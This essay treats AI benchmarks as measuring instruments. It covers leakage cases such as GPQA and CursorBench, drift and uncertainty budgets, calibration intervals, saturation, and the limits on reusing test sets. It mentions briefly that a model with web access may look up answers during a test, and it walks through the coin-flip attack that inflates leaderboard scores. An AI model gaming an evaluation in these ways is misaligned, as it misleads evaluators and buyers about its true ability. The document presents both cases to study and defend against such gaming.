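BBQ, a test of social bias, is the most awkward case. One of its questions is "Maria and John often go to the gym together, so who is strong?" The right answer is that the passage doesn't contain enough information to tell. A model might choose John because it is biased or just because it reasons badly. Desai and colleagues found that accuracy on BBQ correlates more strongly with reasoning benchmarks than with other bias benchmarks. BBQ is often the only bias result that companies report for new commercial models.

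Some models are better at almost everything, so their scores can correlate even on tests of different abilities, which is one weakness in this evidence. Similarly, height and vocabulary rise together in a group of children of different ages, but height isn't a measure of vocabulary. Desai and colleagues acknowledge that they did not remove such a general factor, so reasoning and knowledge may be more distinct than their correlations suggest. Their method did separate some concepts. Models that scored well on refusing harmful requests tended to score badly on tests of excessive refusal, as one would expect. And a general factor would not make BBQ accuracy better evidence about bias.

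Safety benchmarks have the same trouble in a more serious form. Yu and colleagues reviewed 210 of them and concluded that few attempt traceable calibration. They give no count for that finding, but name MEDFAIR, which links fairness metrics to established measures of clinical performance, as a notable exception. Their nearby counts, which they describe as indicative, are:

| Feature | Benchmarks out of 210 |
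|---|---|
| Ground their definitions or proxies in an established framework, regulation or social standard | 79 (38%) |
| Rely mainly or wholly on pass/fail rates | 166 (79%) |
| Use fixed, predefined data | 186 (89%) |

The 79 benchmarks can't all be counted as traceable, because a benchmark can take its definition of harm from a regulation and still have no known relation between its score and any harm. For example, Yu and colleagues point out that halving a toxicity score doesn't show that users see half as much harm. A use limit would matter most for the 186 fixed datasets, since their items can leak.

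### How far a limited chain goes

An evaluator can decide whether to retire a benchmark without knowing what "reasoning" is. Koyejo advises asking which decision a score is valid for, and for retirement the evaluator only needs to trace the score to a named population of tasks under stated conditions. Suppose a model scores 80% on the bug reports in routine use and 65% on reserved ones from the same draw, a gap far larger than chance would explain. The public score then no longer describes the population, and the evaluator can act on that.

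The reply works, but it concedes a lot. BBQ could pass such a check for years, as long as accuracy on the old questions matched accuracy on new ones of the same type. The short chain would be intact, and companies could keep presenting a test that mostly tracks reasoning as evidence about bias. A use limit can catch a benchmark that has deteriorated, but finding those that were flawed from the start requires other methods.

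It also requires someone to have defined the population early enough. For the many benchmarks built from convenient data, an evaluator can try to reconstruct how the items were made and write new ones. The ImageNet result suggests that she may find a gap of 11 points or more and be unable to tell whether it comes from drift or from harder questions. She could still compare the models' rankings, which held up well for ImageNet, but Koyejo warns that they may not when some developers have trained for the test more than others.

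The reference must also include a version number. *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem* found that new versions of benchmarks did not always preserve the scale, so the same score can mean something different in a new version, even without a leak.

A defined population is the best of the three references for a retirement decision because it is the easiest to re-measure and has the smallest known uncertainty. Human times can make the result easier to interpret, and real-work data can show whether the population was worth choosing.

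### An uncertainty budget

How much drift is acceptable depends on what else is uncertain. Metrologists list every source of uncertainty in a budget and combine the independent ones with the sum-of-squares rule used for the inspector's weights. The budget below is for a model that scores 80% on 500 items. All its figures are invented except the sampling error.

| Source | Standard uncertainty, in points |
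|---|---|
| Sampling of 500 items | 1.8 |
| Setup, such as prompts and tools | 2.0 |
| Wrong answer keys | 1.5 |
| Suspected drift | 3.0 |
| Combined | 4.3 |

The drift figure is a guess until someone compares the items with reserved or fresh ones, but it accounts for nearly half of the sum of squares. Using 5,000 items instead of 500 would barely help, because it would reduce the sampling error to 0.6 but the combined uncertainty only to 3.9.

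Now suppose a buyer requires a success rate of at least 75% on the reference tasks, so the model has a margin of 5 points. If the errors follow a bell curve and the buyer knows nothing else about the model, the chance that it really falls short grows with the drift term:

| Suspected drift | Combined uncertainty | Chance the true rate is below 75% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.1 | 5% |
| 2 | 3.7 | 9% |
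| 3 | 4.3 | 12% |
| 4 | 5.0 | 16% |
| 6 | 6.7 | 23% |

A buyer who accepts a 10% risk of error should stop relying on this benchmark when the drift term reaches about 2.4 points. At 3 points, it is already past that limit. A buyer who wants a risk below 5% should never have used it for a 5-point margin, because the risk is slightly above 5% even without drift. The same benchmark could still be used for years to distinguish a model that scores 80% from one that scores 50%.

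The table probably understates the risk from leaked benchmarks, because it treats drift as equally likely to raise or lower a score, and leaks mostly raise scores. Even if the buyer knew that leakage had added exactly 3 points, the real margin would be 2 points and the risk about 26%.

If two models score 80% and 75%, and all their errors are independent, the uncertainty of the 5-point difference is about 6.1 points. But when both models answer the same items under the same conditions, much of the error from an unusually easy set of questions or a wrong answer key cancels because it affects both scores. Drift cancels only if the leaked answers raised both scores equally. It won't cancel if one developer trained its model before the answers appeared online and the other trained afterwards.

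## What makes benchmark scores drift, and which kind of limit fits

The drift figure in the uncertainty budget was a guess. To replace it with a measurement, an evaluator has to know when to check for drift, which depends on the cause. NIST's *Good Measurement Practice for Assignment and Adjustment of Calibration Intervals* (2019) notes that measurement processes "often deteriorate with time or use". The BIPM's kilograms deteriorated with both. Benchmarks can deteriorate with time, with use, or because of a single accident.

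### How questions and answers leak

Posting a benchmark's questions and answers on the web even once does damage that keeps growing. People copy the questions into blog posts and other datasets, and each new model is trained on a later copy of the web. None of this depends on how often anyone runs the benchmark.

A leak also affects only some models, whereas a kilogram that has lost 35 µg is too light for every customer. A leaked question is still a fair test of a model whose training ended before the leak. An evaluator therefore needs a list of exposure dates to compare with each model's training dates. With a single expiry date for the benchmark, the evaluator would discard good measurements of older models.

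Testing a commercial model can expose private questions, because the evaluator normally sends them to the developer's servers. If she also uses one of that company's models to grade the answers, she may send the answer key too. The harm depends on whether the company keeps the requests and trains on them, which outsiders can rarely check. The number of runs matters little, because the first full run of 500 questions exposes all 500 and a second run on the same company's model exposes almost nothing new. Testing another company's model exposes the whole set to that company too.

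A model with web access may also look up the answers during the test. This can begin when the answers go online or when the evaluator first gives the model a search tool. Unlike the other leaks, this one is reversible. The model has learned nothing permanently, so the evaluator can block the pages and repeat the test.

### Reworded test questions: GPQA

A German research consortium released Soofi S, an open German and English language model, in July 2026. *A Sovereign, Open-Source Foundation Model for German and English* (Droste, Fitzek and colleagues, 2026) discloses that the model's training data contained reworded questions from GPQA, a benchmark of difficult science questions.

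The consortium had built a dataset called QA-base from reworded versions of the training questions in 25 standard benchmarks. Many benchmarks have both training questions, which models may learn from, and test questions, which they should not see. GPQA has only test questions, but Hugging Face, the website that hosts it, gave them its default label, "train". The consortium's software selected questions by label, so it reworded the GPQA test questions and added them to QA-base, in English and in machine-translated German.

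QA-base made up only about 0.05% of the data for the late phase of training, and GPQA questions were only part of QA-base. The team tracked the model's benchmark scores during this phase and noticed nothing odd. The score on GPQA-Diamond, a subset of GPQA, rose gradually from 32.3 to 43.4. That 11.1-point gain was between the gains on the science and mathematics part of MMLU (9.0 points) and on HumanEval (18.3 points). Droste and colleagues concluded that such slow inflation looks the same as real improvement, and said they had never treated score tracking as a defence against contamination.

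Comparing Soofi S with Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Nano, which has the same architecture but was trained on different data, gave a better clue. The Decoder's *German AI consortium releases Soofi S, an open 30B model* (2026) puts Soofi S 9.6 points ahead of Nemotron on GPQA-Diamond in the results before the correction. Soofi S led by only 1.1 points on the science and mathematics part of MMLU and trailed by 0.2 points on MMLU-Pro, a harder set of academic questions. This is weak evidence, because GPQA-Diamond has only 198 questions and Soofi S also led by 15.4 points on a set of competition mathematics problems. Still, the gap was a good reason to look at the data.

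Outsiders found the questions by examining the published dataset. The team removed GPQA from its results, recalculated the averages for all 16 models and released a corrected QA-base. It also withdrew a "held-out" group of benchmarks from the first version of its report because the group included GPQA. The same labelling mistake had let in three other benchmarks, but the team had not reported scores on them.

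The consortium now checks each source against a list of approved training sets, which directly addresses the mistake. It also screens its training data for word sequences that appear in its tests. That screening would probably have missed the GPQA questions, because a rewording or a German translation shares few word sequences with the original.

Difficult questions may be less likely to leak into training data. Esposito and Zhang (2026), in *The Benchmark Ceiling*, a working paper on how benchmarks lose value, argue that they leak less often because specialists write them in controlled settings and fewer people circulate them. Specialists wrote GPQA's questions, but these still entered training data because of one misleading label.

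One participant in the project told The Decoder that the incident showed the value of openness, since outsiders could find the problem only because the data was public. That is a fair point, but it also has the worrying implication that a company that keeps its training data secret could make the same mistake and nobody outside could find it.

### A leak around a private benchmark: CursorBench

Keeping test questions private doesn't rule out an accident either. Cursor sells a code editor with a built-in AI assistant. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, describes CursorBench as the company's internal test suite, with ambiguous, multi-file tasks taken from real sessions in the editor.

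Cursor trained Grok 4.5 jointly with SpaceXAI. In a footnote to the launch announcement, *Introducing Grok 4.5*, Cursor said that the training data accidentally included an earlier snapshot of its codebase, which gave the model an advantage on CursorBench. The company called the exact impact unclear and left the score out of the announcement. It also removed the snapshot from the data for future models and said it was working on a larger update to the benchmark.

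Cursor didn't explain how the snapshot helps. It likely helps because some tasks concern Cursor's own code, and a model already exposed to that code can find the relevant parts more easily. The test questions themselves may never have leaked.

Cursor also trained the model on trillions of tokens (words or pieces of words) recording how people use its editor, the kind of activity that CursorBench samples. If the reference tasks are sessions in Cursor, this training makes the model better at them, and the higher score is accurate. The snapshot is a problem if the score is meant to show how the model handles code it has never seen.

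The published record is not entirely clear, because a Cursor product page lists CursorBench among its Grok 4.5 results but the announcement leaves it out. Cursor reported that the later Grok 4.7 scored 48.6% on CursorBench 4.1. To compare the two models fairly, a buyer would need scores for both on the same CursorBench version and an estimate of how much the snapshot helped Grok 4.5.

### Drift without a leak

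Developers also use benchmarks to choose between versions of a model. The Soofi S team ran a final training stage, then discarded the result because it showed no clear benchmark improvement. One such decision does little harm, but every score includes some luck, and a developer who compares many versions will tend to keep a lucky one. The harm grows with the number of comparisons, at a rate statisticians can estimate, which makes this the closest benchmark equivalent to a lamp that changes as it burns. But developers make most of these comparisons on their own computers, where the creators of a public benchmark can't count them.

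They may also train models on the type of task that a benchmark contains, much as a student practises on past exam papers. Apart from the GPQA mistake, this was the purpose of QA-base, and Droste and colleagues point to similar data in the training of Nemotron 3 and another open model, Olmo 3. The score still correctly describes performance on questions of that type, but it gradually becomes misleading as evidence of general reasoning or programming ability.

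The programming results for Soofi S suggest how this might look:

| Benchmark | Soofi S | Olmo 3 32B | Nemotron 3 Nano |
|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval | 73.8 | 63.0 | 72.2 |
| MBPP | 70.2 | 62.8 | 67.5 |
| LBPP | 31.0 | 32.1 | 38.1 |

Soofi S leads on HumanEval and on MBPP, a similar set of problems, but is last on LBPP, which Droste and colleagues describe as contamination-aware. Practice on the familiar format could explain the reversal, as could an undiscovered leak or LBPP's greater difficulty and possibly different mix of skills. This kind of drift grows as training methods spread, and appears in steps when developers release new models.

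### Five ways to set an interval

*Guidelines for the determination of recalibration intervals of measuring equipment* (2022), published by ILAC and the International Organization of Legal Metrology (OIML), describes five methods for revising the time between calibrations. Its definition of measuring equipment includes software and reference data, so the methods extend fairly naturally to benchmarks. A laboratory first estimates an interval from 14 factors, including the uncertainty it needs, the equipment's tendency to drift and how heavily people will use it, then adjusts the interval as results come in. ILAC and OIML say that no single method suits all equipment.

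The simplest method is *staircase adjustment*. If a calibration shows that the error is comfortably within the tolerance, the laboratory lengthens the next interval or leaves it unchanged. Otherwise, it shortens the interval. Under the 2022 edition, the laboratory decides what counts as comfortable. The 2007 edition, ILAC and OIML's *Guidelines for the determination of calibration intervals of measuring instruments*, gave 80% of the tolerance as an example.

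Suppose an evaluator tolerates 3 points of drift, 80% of which is 2.4 points. After six months she compares the benchmark with fresh items. If the routine items give scores 1 point too high, she might wait nine months before the next check, but if they give scores 2.7 points too high, she might wait only three months. The staircase suits slow drift, such as the gradual spread of practice on a task type. It is risky when conditions change suddenly, as they did at the BIPM in 2004 after a decade of good results. ILAC and OIML also warn against extending the interval too far, because a laboratory that discovers a fault late may have to recall many results.

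With a *control chart*, the laboratory plots successive results against time and calculates their scatter and average drift to estimate when the drift will reach the tolerance. This suits steady drift, provided the scatter is small enough. Suppose a benchmark's scores inflate by 0.5 points a quarter, and each quarterly measurement of the inflation has an independent standard error of 2.5 points. The evaluator would need 11 measurements before the slope exceeded twice its standard error, and by then the scores would have inflated by 5 points.

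The chart also needs an independent comparison. The Soofi S team plotted GPQA scores throughout the late phase of training, but without a comparison set it couldn't tell inflation from progress. Even a sudden jump may have nothing to do with leakage. Soofi S's score on one set of mathematics problems rose from 9.8% to 79.4% after the team stopped the test software from cutting off long solutions.

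An *in-use time* limit is counted in hours of use instead of calendar months. ILAC and OIML give standard lamps and thermocouples used at extreme temperatures as examples. The equivalent for a benchmark is a limit on the number of scored runs. This suits the damage caused by choosing models by score, because that damage builds up with use.

But according to OIML and ILAC, in-use time is unsuitable for equipment that drifts or deteriorates when nobody is using it. Public benchmarks deteriorate this way, because their questions can spread to new web pages and into the training data of new models even if nobody runs them for a year. Under a limit on runs, such a benchmark would still appear sound just because it had become unpopular.

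Two other objections to in-use time apply to benchmarks. ILAC and OIML consider it unsuitable for passive standards such as resistors, which need no power supply, and they warn that users can interfere with timers. A public set of questions is also passive, and anyone can download it and run it as often as they like without telling its creators. A private benchmark that runs only on the evaluator's own server is more like a lamp, because she can log every run. Even so, her log would miss an accidental leak into someone's training data, as the CursorBench case shows.

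Accidents call for *frequent quick checks*, which ILAC and OIML also call black-box testing. The laboratory checks a few critical properties at least daily and sends the equipment for a full calibration only if a check fails. An evaluator could similarly search the web for her private questions, look for them in any training data that developers publish, or test each new model on a small set of reserved items.

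A quick check can detect only the problems it was designed for. ILAC and OIML caution that the equipment may be failing in a property the check doesn't measure, and that the checking device can itself drift. Likewise, searching for leaked benchmark items by their exact wording misses translations. Checks that use few items also miss small effects. With 50 items and a true success rate of 80%, the standard error is 5.7 percentage points, so the check would reveal only a large leak.

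The remaining category, *other statistical approaches*, covers methods such as pooling the records of many instruments. The 2007 edition recommends these for large groups of identical instruments. If a hundred thermometers of the same model have failed at various ages, a laboratory can estimate how long the next one will last. Benchmarks are far less alike than thermometers, but pooled data could still help evaluators choose a first interval for a benchmark with no history.

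ILAC and OIML do not recommend fixed intervals unless a normative document, such as a reference measurement procedure or a consensus standard, sets them. They want laboratories to calibrate new equipment more often at first so that any trend shows, and to keep reviewing the interval. A rule that every benchmark expires after two years would therefore depart from good laboratory practice unless a recognised standard set the period. Writing that standard would require evidence of how quickly benchmarks deteriorate.

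### Does age show when a benchmark has gone bad?

In *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026) collected some of the most relevant evidence, although they studied saturation, not leakage. They took benchmarks from 61 reports by major AI developers and from highly cited papers, then added others to cover missing types, for a final set of 60 text-only benchmarks. A team of 23 researchers recorded details such as age, size, format and whether the test data was public, and the analysis covered 14 properties related to saturation.

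To measure saturation, they compared the best model's score, *s*₁, with the fifth-best, *s*₅:

R = (*s*₁ − *s*₅) / SE  and  S = exp(−R²)

SE is the standard error of the gap between the two scores. If the gap is small compared with its standard error, S is close to 1. Akhtar and colleagues counted a benchmark as saturated if S was at least 0.7, and 29 of the 60 met this threshold. The saturated share rose with benchmark age, from 42.9% of those released in the previous two years to 54.5% of those more than five years old, but this trend was not statistically significant.

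The count depends heavily on how they calculated the error. They used the square root of the number of items instead of the number itself, to stop a few enormous benchmarks from dominating. Suppose the best and fifth-best models score 90% and 87% on 1,000 items. The usual formula gives a standard error of 1.4 points for the gap and an S of about 0.01, so the benchmark is far from saturated. With the square root, the standard error is 8.0 points and S is 0.87, so the benchmark counts as saturated.

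When Akhtar and colleagues tested this choice by using the usual formula instead, the benchmarks stayed in much the same order, with a rank correlation of 0.92, but only 18.3% stayed in the same one of five saturation bands. Most of the others moved to a neighbouring band. The ranking is therefore much more reliable than the claim that nearly half the benchmarks are saturated. Their finding that larger benchmarks are less saturated also follows partly from the formula, which includes the number of items.

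The comparison also can't show how any one benchmark changed, because it covers benchmarks of different ages at one point in time. Most had to appear in at least five developer reports or attract many citations to be included. If developers stopped reporting some older benchmarks because scores had saturated, the remaining ones would make ageing look slower than it is.

### Why saturation is different from contamination

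Esposito and Zhang's model helps to separate the two problems. They write an item's power to discriminate between models as

*d* = φ(θ − *c*)(1 − *z*)

where θ is the item's difficulty, *c* is the capability of the best models and *z*, from 0 to 1, is the item's exposure to leaks or deliberate optimisation. The function φ is largest when the difficulty matches the models' capability. If its maximum is 1, *d* can fall to 0.5 because models have improved until φ is 0.5, with no leak at all. It can also fall to 0.5 because *z* has risen to 0.5 while the models' true capability has stayed the same. Someone who sees only the loss of discrimination can't tell which has happened.

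A leak can even make a benchmark look less saturated. Suppose five models all score 80% on 1,000 items, so S is 1. If one developer then accidentally trains on the answers and its model's score rises to 95%, the gap between first and fifth becomes 15 points and S falls to 0.03. The benchmark seems to separate the models well only because that one score is inflated.

A saturated benchmark can still be accurate. Akhtar and colleagues point out that saturation may mean that models have mastered the task. A buyer who needs a 75% success rate can safely use a test on which every model truly succeeds 98% of the time, though it won't help her choose the best one. Scores can also plateau because the scoring is faulty, as in the coding benchmark SWE-bench Verified.

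Akhtar and colleagues found no meaningful difference in saturation between public and private benchmarks, and rejected the hypothesis that public ones saturate faster. This finding also needs care, because only 4 of the 60 benchmarks were private. If two of those four had been saturated, a 95% confidence interval for the true rate among private benchmarks would run from about 7% to 93%.

More data might well confirm the result, because private questions can't stop models from getting better. Evaluators keep questions private to prevent models from memorising them, and the study didn't measure memorisation. It therefore gives evaluators no reason to publish their private questions.

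Akhtar and colleagues offer a little evidence about use. After allowing for age, they found no significant link between saturation and how often researchers cited a benchmark or developers reported it. The correlation for citations was 0.22, but with so few benchmarks, the true value could be anywhere from about zero to 0.45. Citations are also a poor substitute for a count of runs or leaks. The results don't justify a fixed retirement age, but age is a reasonable basis for deciding when to check a benchmark if nobody has a better record. Akhtar and colleagues recommend that creators decide in advance how they will revise or retire a benchmark once the best models become statistically indistinguishable.

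### Choosing a trigger

Benchmarks need limits on both use and age, with a review due at whichever comes first, much as cars often have a service interval in both miles and months. They also need an immediate review after any known leak. The table shows which trigger fits each problem. It includes saturation because that can also end a benchmark's usefulness, although it isn't drift in what a score stands for.

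| Type of drift | How the damage grows | Best trigger | What a use counter would miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publication and web crawling | At publication, then over time as copies spread | Publication date, followed by regular calendar checks | Copies that spread while nobody runs the benchmark |
| Training on reworded items | In one event for each affected model | Inspection of training data, and a comparison with fresh items for each new model | The whole event |
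| Accidental training on related private material | In one event for each affected model | The developer's disclosure, or an unexpected lead on the benchmark | The whole event |
| Exposure through a model's interface | In a step with each new company that receives the items | First full run with each company | Whether the company kept the items or trained on them |
| Choosing models by score | With each scored comparison | A limit on scored comparisons | Private runs on downloaded copies |
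| Training aimed at the task type | Over time, in steps as new models appear | Staircase or control chart, using a different set of tasks | Practice on similar questions |
| Looking up answers during a test | From the day a model can reach the answers | A check of the model's search records after every run with web access | Whether the model found the answers |
| Saturation | As models improve | A regular check of the gap between the best models | Progress that developers make without running the benchmark |

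## Setting a number: how many uses a test set can bear

A limit on scored comparisons is useful only if someone can say how many are too many. Computer scientists have studied this since about 2014, mostly for machine-learning competitions. Their formulas give an error in percentage points for a given number of test items and scores. Real test sets have lasted far longer than the most cautious formulas would allow, so an evaluator who wants a sensible limit needs both the formulas and evidence of how long past test sets have lasted.

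### Spoiling a test with scores alone

Kaggle, a website that hosts machine-learning competitions, gives competitors the test questions but withholds the answers. Competitors upload predictions, see how they score on part of the test and try again. *The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) describes an attack that needs only those scores.

A competitor can raise her score on a test of 500 yes/no questions from 50% to about 60% without seeing an answer or learning anything about the subject. She uploads 100 lists of coin flips, which score 50% on average with a standard deviation of 2.2 points. She keeps the 50 or so that scored above 50%, which average about 51.8%, and takes their majority answer to each question. Each list she kept is right slightly more often than wrong, and the vote adds up these small advantages, so the combined list scores about 60%. On any other questions it would still score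 50%.

Blum and Hardt simulated the attack with 12,000 answers, 4,000 of which counted towards the public score. The public score kept improving with more submissions, while performance on the other 8,000 stayed at chance. Kaggle rounded scores to five decimal places, but rounding helps only if it is coarser than about 1/√*n*, which is 1.6 percentage points for 4,000 items and 4.5 for 500.

An honest developer who keeps the changes that raise her score does something similar without meaning to, because some of those changes will help only on these items.

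### Models fixed in advance

The simplest case is an evaluator who lists all the models before she scores any of them. She has drawn *n* items at random from the reference tasks. For a single model, a standard result called Hoeffding's inequality limits the chance that the score differs from the true success rate by more than ε to 2e^(−2ε²*n*). With *k* models, the chance that at least one score is that far off is at most the sum of the separate chances, 2*k*e^(−2ε²*n*). If she accepts a total risk of δ, she sets the two equal and solves for ε:

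ε = √(ln(2*k*/δ) / (2*n*))

With δ = 0.05, she can be 95% confident that every score is within the following margins:

| Models | 500 items | 5,000 items |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6.1 points | 1.9 points |
| 100 | 9.1 points | 2.9 points |
| 10,000 | 11.4 points | 3.6 points |

The number of models appears inside a logarithm in the formula, so testing 10,000 models instead of one doesn't even double the margin. Using ten times as many items cuts the margin by more than two-thirds. The margin for one model is wider than the sampling error in the uncertainty budget (1.8 points, or about 3.5 points at 95% confidence) because Hoeffding's inequality holds for any success rate and any number of items.

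Blum and Hardt also prove that no way of reporting scores can do much better in the worst case. Even when the models are fixed in advance, the error in the best score can be of the order of √(ln *k* / *n*). But a limit on use would hardly matter if evaluators tested only such models.

### When earlier scores shape the next model

The derivation fails once a developer uses one score to design her next model, because that model depends partly on which items happened to be in the test. The coin-flip attack shows that the error can then grow like √(*k*/*n*), without a logarithm, which would slow its growth.

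An evaluator could avoid the problem by never using an item twice. To test 100 models, she would divide her 500 items into 100 sets of five. No score could then influence a later model's result, but a score based on five items has a standard error of up to 22 points. This error also grows like √(*k*/*n*), so with a fixed stock of items, using each item only once reduces precision about as much as the attack does.

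*Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2015) proposed a cheaper defence. The developer works freely on a training set but can reach the test set, or holdout, only through a program that compares her model's results on the two sets. If the results are close, the program only confirms this, which reveals very little about the holdout. If they are far apart, it returns a value with carefully chosen random noise added to hide the contribution of any one test item. The noise comes from differential privacy, a set of methods for publishing statistics without revealing much about any one person's record. Google Research's *The reusable holdout* (2015) explains that the protection weakens somewhat but still holds when one answer influences the next question.

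Under this scheme the number of questions can be exponential in *n*, as long as the developer overfits no more than about *n*² times. *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* (2019) states that adding noise allows quadratically more queries than the standard method in the worst case. The error after *k* queries is then about *k*^(1/4)/√*n*, which stays the same if *k* grows in proportion to *n*². Dwork and colleagues also cite proofs that, under cryptographic assumptions, no efficient method can accurately answer many more than *n*² such questions.

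The scheme is hard to apply to language models because it needs a training set drawn from the same population as the holdout, and a model trained on much of the web has no such set. An evaluator could instead use published items from the same draw as the holdout, as long as she can tell whether developers have trained on them.

Blum and Hardt's own remedy, the Ladder, is simpler. It returns a new score only if the model beats the developer's previous best by a margin. Otherwise it repeats that best score, so the developer learns only that the attempt failed. In one version, the margin is the standard error of the difference between the new model's score and the previous best model's on the same items.

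Suppose a test set has 500 items and the previous best score is 80%. A new model scores 81%, getting 30 items right that the old one missed and missing 25 that the old one got right. This 1-point gain is smaller than the standard error of the difference, 1.5 points, so the Ladder reports 80% again. The next model gains 30 items and loses 20 compared with the same old model, which gives it a score of 82%. Its 2-point gain is larger than the standard error of 1.4 points, so the developer sees the new score.

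Under the coin-flip attack, the Ladder's error was no larger than chance alone would produce. Each new record is harder for a random list to beat than the last, so the number of records grows only with the logarithm of the number of submissions.

Blum and Hardt also reran a Kaggle competition using the Ladder, with 1,785 valid submissions from 200 teams, and the rankings barely changed. When they tested the public top ten on the private data, only two of the other nine differed significantly from the leader, so the small differences that the Ladder hides were mostly noise.

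One weakness is that each developer needs a separate Ladder. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) finds that the number of items needed for a given accuracy grows in proportion to the number of accounts. A company that enters models under several names, or shares its results with another company, weakens the protection.

### Comparing the rates

The table shows the result of each formula for 500 items. The first row includes every constant, but the other three omit them, so their figures show growth and are not forecasts.

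| Method | Error grows like | 100 scores | 10,000 scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models fixed in advance | √(ln(2*k*/δ) / (2*n*)) | 9 points | 11 points |
| Exact scores, models chosen after seeing them | √(*k*/*n*) | 45 points | No useful limit |
| Noise added, as in the reusable holdout | *k*^(1/4)/√*n* | 14 points | 45 points |
| The Ladder | (ln *k* / *n*)^(1/3) | 21 points | 26 points |

The Ladder looks worse than noise at 100 scores and better at 10,000, but unlike noise, it gives an accurate value only for the best model so far. Blum and Hardt could avoid the limit on efficient methods because they gave up accurate scores for the other models. Hardt (2017), in *Climbing a shaky ladder*, later improved the Ladder's dependence on *n* from 1/*n*^(1/3) to 1/*n*^0.4 by adding randomness. For 500 items, again without constants, that is a change from 13 points to 8.

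The constants in Blum and Hardt's full theorem make its guarantee too weak, from the start, to be a basis for retiring a benchmark. With 500 items, 100 submissions and 95% confidence, the best choice of margin guarantees an error of no more than about 42 points. With 10,000 items, the figure is still about 15 points. The theorem covers a developer who does everything possible to exploit the scores, and most developers don't behave like that.

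### ImageNet and CIFAR-10 after a decade of use

Researchers tuned image-recognition models on the same public test images from ImageNet and CIFAR-10, a smaller benchmark with ten types of object, for almost ten years. This makes the two benchmarks a natural test of the theory. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) built new test sets of 10,000 images for ImageNet and 2,000 for CIFAR-10, repeating the original procedures as closely as they could. Accuracy was 11 to 14 points lower on the new ImageNet set and 3 to 15 points lower on the new CIFAR-10 set.

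Recht and colleagues split the fall into overfitting to the old images, a difference in difficulty between the old and new images, and sampling luck. With 10,000 images, luck accounts for about a point. To separate the other two, they compared older models with newer ones. Newer models followed more rounds of tuning on the old images, so overfitting should have made their scores fall further.

| Benchmark and model | Old test | New test | Fall |
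|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, AlexNet (older) | 56.5% | 44.0% | 12.5 points |
| ImageNet, best model tested | 82.9% | 72.2% | 10.7 points |
| CIFAR-10, cudaconvnet (older) | 88.5% | 77.5% | 11.0 points |
| CIFAR-10, best model tested | 98.4% | 95.5% | 2.9 points |

The newer models lost less accuracy between the old tests and the new ones. Across all the models, each extra point of accuracy on the old test corresponded to about 1.1 extra points on the new ImageNet test and 1.7 on the new CIFAR-10 test.

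The better models' smaller drops in accuracy are partly arithmetic, since a model near 100% can make several times as many mistakes and lose only a few points. The best CIFAR-10 model's error rate nearly tripled, from 1.6% to 4.5%, while the older model's only doubled. The smaller drops are therefore weaker evidence than they seem. The order of the models hardly changed, which is harder to explain away.

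Recht and colleagues also showed that difficulty alone could produce a fall of this size. They paid workers to pick out photographs that matched each label, then built three correctly labelled ImageNet test sets from the same pool, based on how many workers had selected each image. Compared with the original test, average accuracy was 11.8 points lower on one set, 3.2 points lower on another and 2.1 points higher on the set that workers agreed on most.

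The design can't rule out overfitting that lowered every model's new score by the same amount. Recht and colleagues acknowledge that testing for this probably requires images from the original draw that someone had kept hidden for years, and they knew of none.

### The Kaggle record

Kaggle competitions come close to that design. Kaggle randomly splits the test set into a public part, used for the scores competitors see, and a private part, used once to decide the winner. In *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning*, Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues compared the two scores in 120 competitions, each with at least 1,000 submissions. If competitors had overfitted, their public scores would be higher than their private ones.

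Roelofs and colleagues focused on 34 competitions scored by simple accuracy, the most popular of which had 35,247 submissions (*k*) and 249,344 public test examples (*n*). For those numbers, √(*k*/*n*) is about 38 points, while the formula for models fixed in advance gives 0.5 points. The public and private scores mostly agreed closely, even among the top tenth of submissions.

A speech-recognition competition was a harder test of reuse, with 24,263 submissions on only 3,171 public examples. Its best submissions scored about a point higher on the private part of the test set than on the public part. In a competition to predict insurance purchases, the leaders' public scores were about a point higher than their private scores.

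Finer statistical tests did find gaps between public and private scores more often than chance would predict, especially among the leading submissions. Roelofs and colleagues point out that their tests treat submissions as independent when many are near-copies, and that a huge test set makes tiny differences statistically significant. They conclude that the effects were typically below one point and question whether limiting reuse makes machine learning more reliable.

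The data don't fully support that last suggestion. Kaggle already limited how often competitors could resubmit, so these test sets remained reliable under restricted use. Competitors also knew that a hidden set would decide the prize, which gave them a reason not to chase the public score that a company seeking a high number for a product launch doesn't have.

The study also offers little reassurance about small tests. Roelofs and colleagues set aside five accuracy competitions with unusually large gaps as special cases. One had a public set of 90 examples, two had private sets of 100 and 209, another drew all its data from seven people, and the fifth did not have a properly random split. The researchers suggest 10,000 examples as a reasonable minimum to protect against overfitting. GPQA-Diamond, with 198 questions, and METR's suite, with 228 tasks, are closer in size to the competitions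 the study set aside than to those without unusually large gaps.

### Why heavy reuse did so little harm

Blum and Hardt's explanation is that people may follow something like the Ladder without being told to, checking whether a new model clearly beats the old best and ignoring small differences. Recht and colleagues add that standard training methods can produce only a limited range of models. Unlike the coin-flip attacker, who can submit any list of answers, a developer can submit only what a trained model predicts.

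*Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* offers a related explanation, that models tend to make the same mistakes. If two models were each right on 80% of items and their errors were independent, exactly one of them would be right on 32% of items. If that happens on only 8% of items, the second model's score adds much less new information about the test. A hundred similar models then use up a test set about as much as a much smaller number of dissimilar ones.

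Recht and colleagues found little evidence for either of the first two explanations, although many of their CIFAR-10 models shared errors. The explanations could all be true at once, and all of them depend on how people built models at the time.

### Models trained on the web

The ImageNet models mostly learned from the same fixed set of training images. The formulas assume that earlier scores are a model's only connection to the test items, which is false for a language model whose training text includes those items. Developers can also use software to try thousands of variations, and an automated search doesn't ignore small gains as a person might.

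Moritz Hardt, who co-wrote the Ladder paper, the Kaggle study and the paper on model similarity, has since become more worried about benchmarks. In an essay for the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, he calls benchmarks "the mistake that made machine learning", because they worked for decades while researchers broke the statistical rules. He argues that they were useful because rankings carried over from one dataset to another, even though scores did not. He cites ImageNot, a dataset of noisy web images that its creators made as unlike ImageNet as possible. When researchers trained the main ImageNet-era designs on it from scratch, the designs ranked in the same order as on ImageNet.

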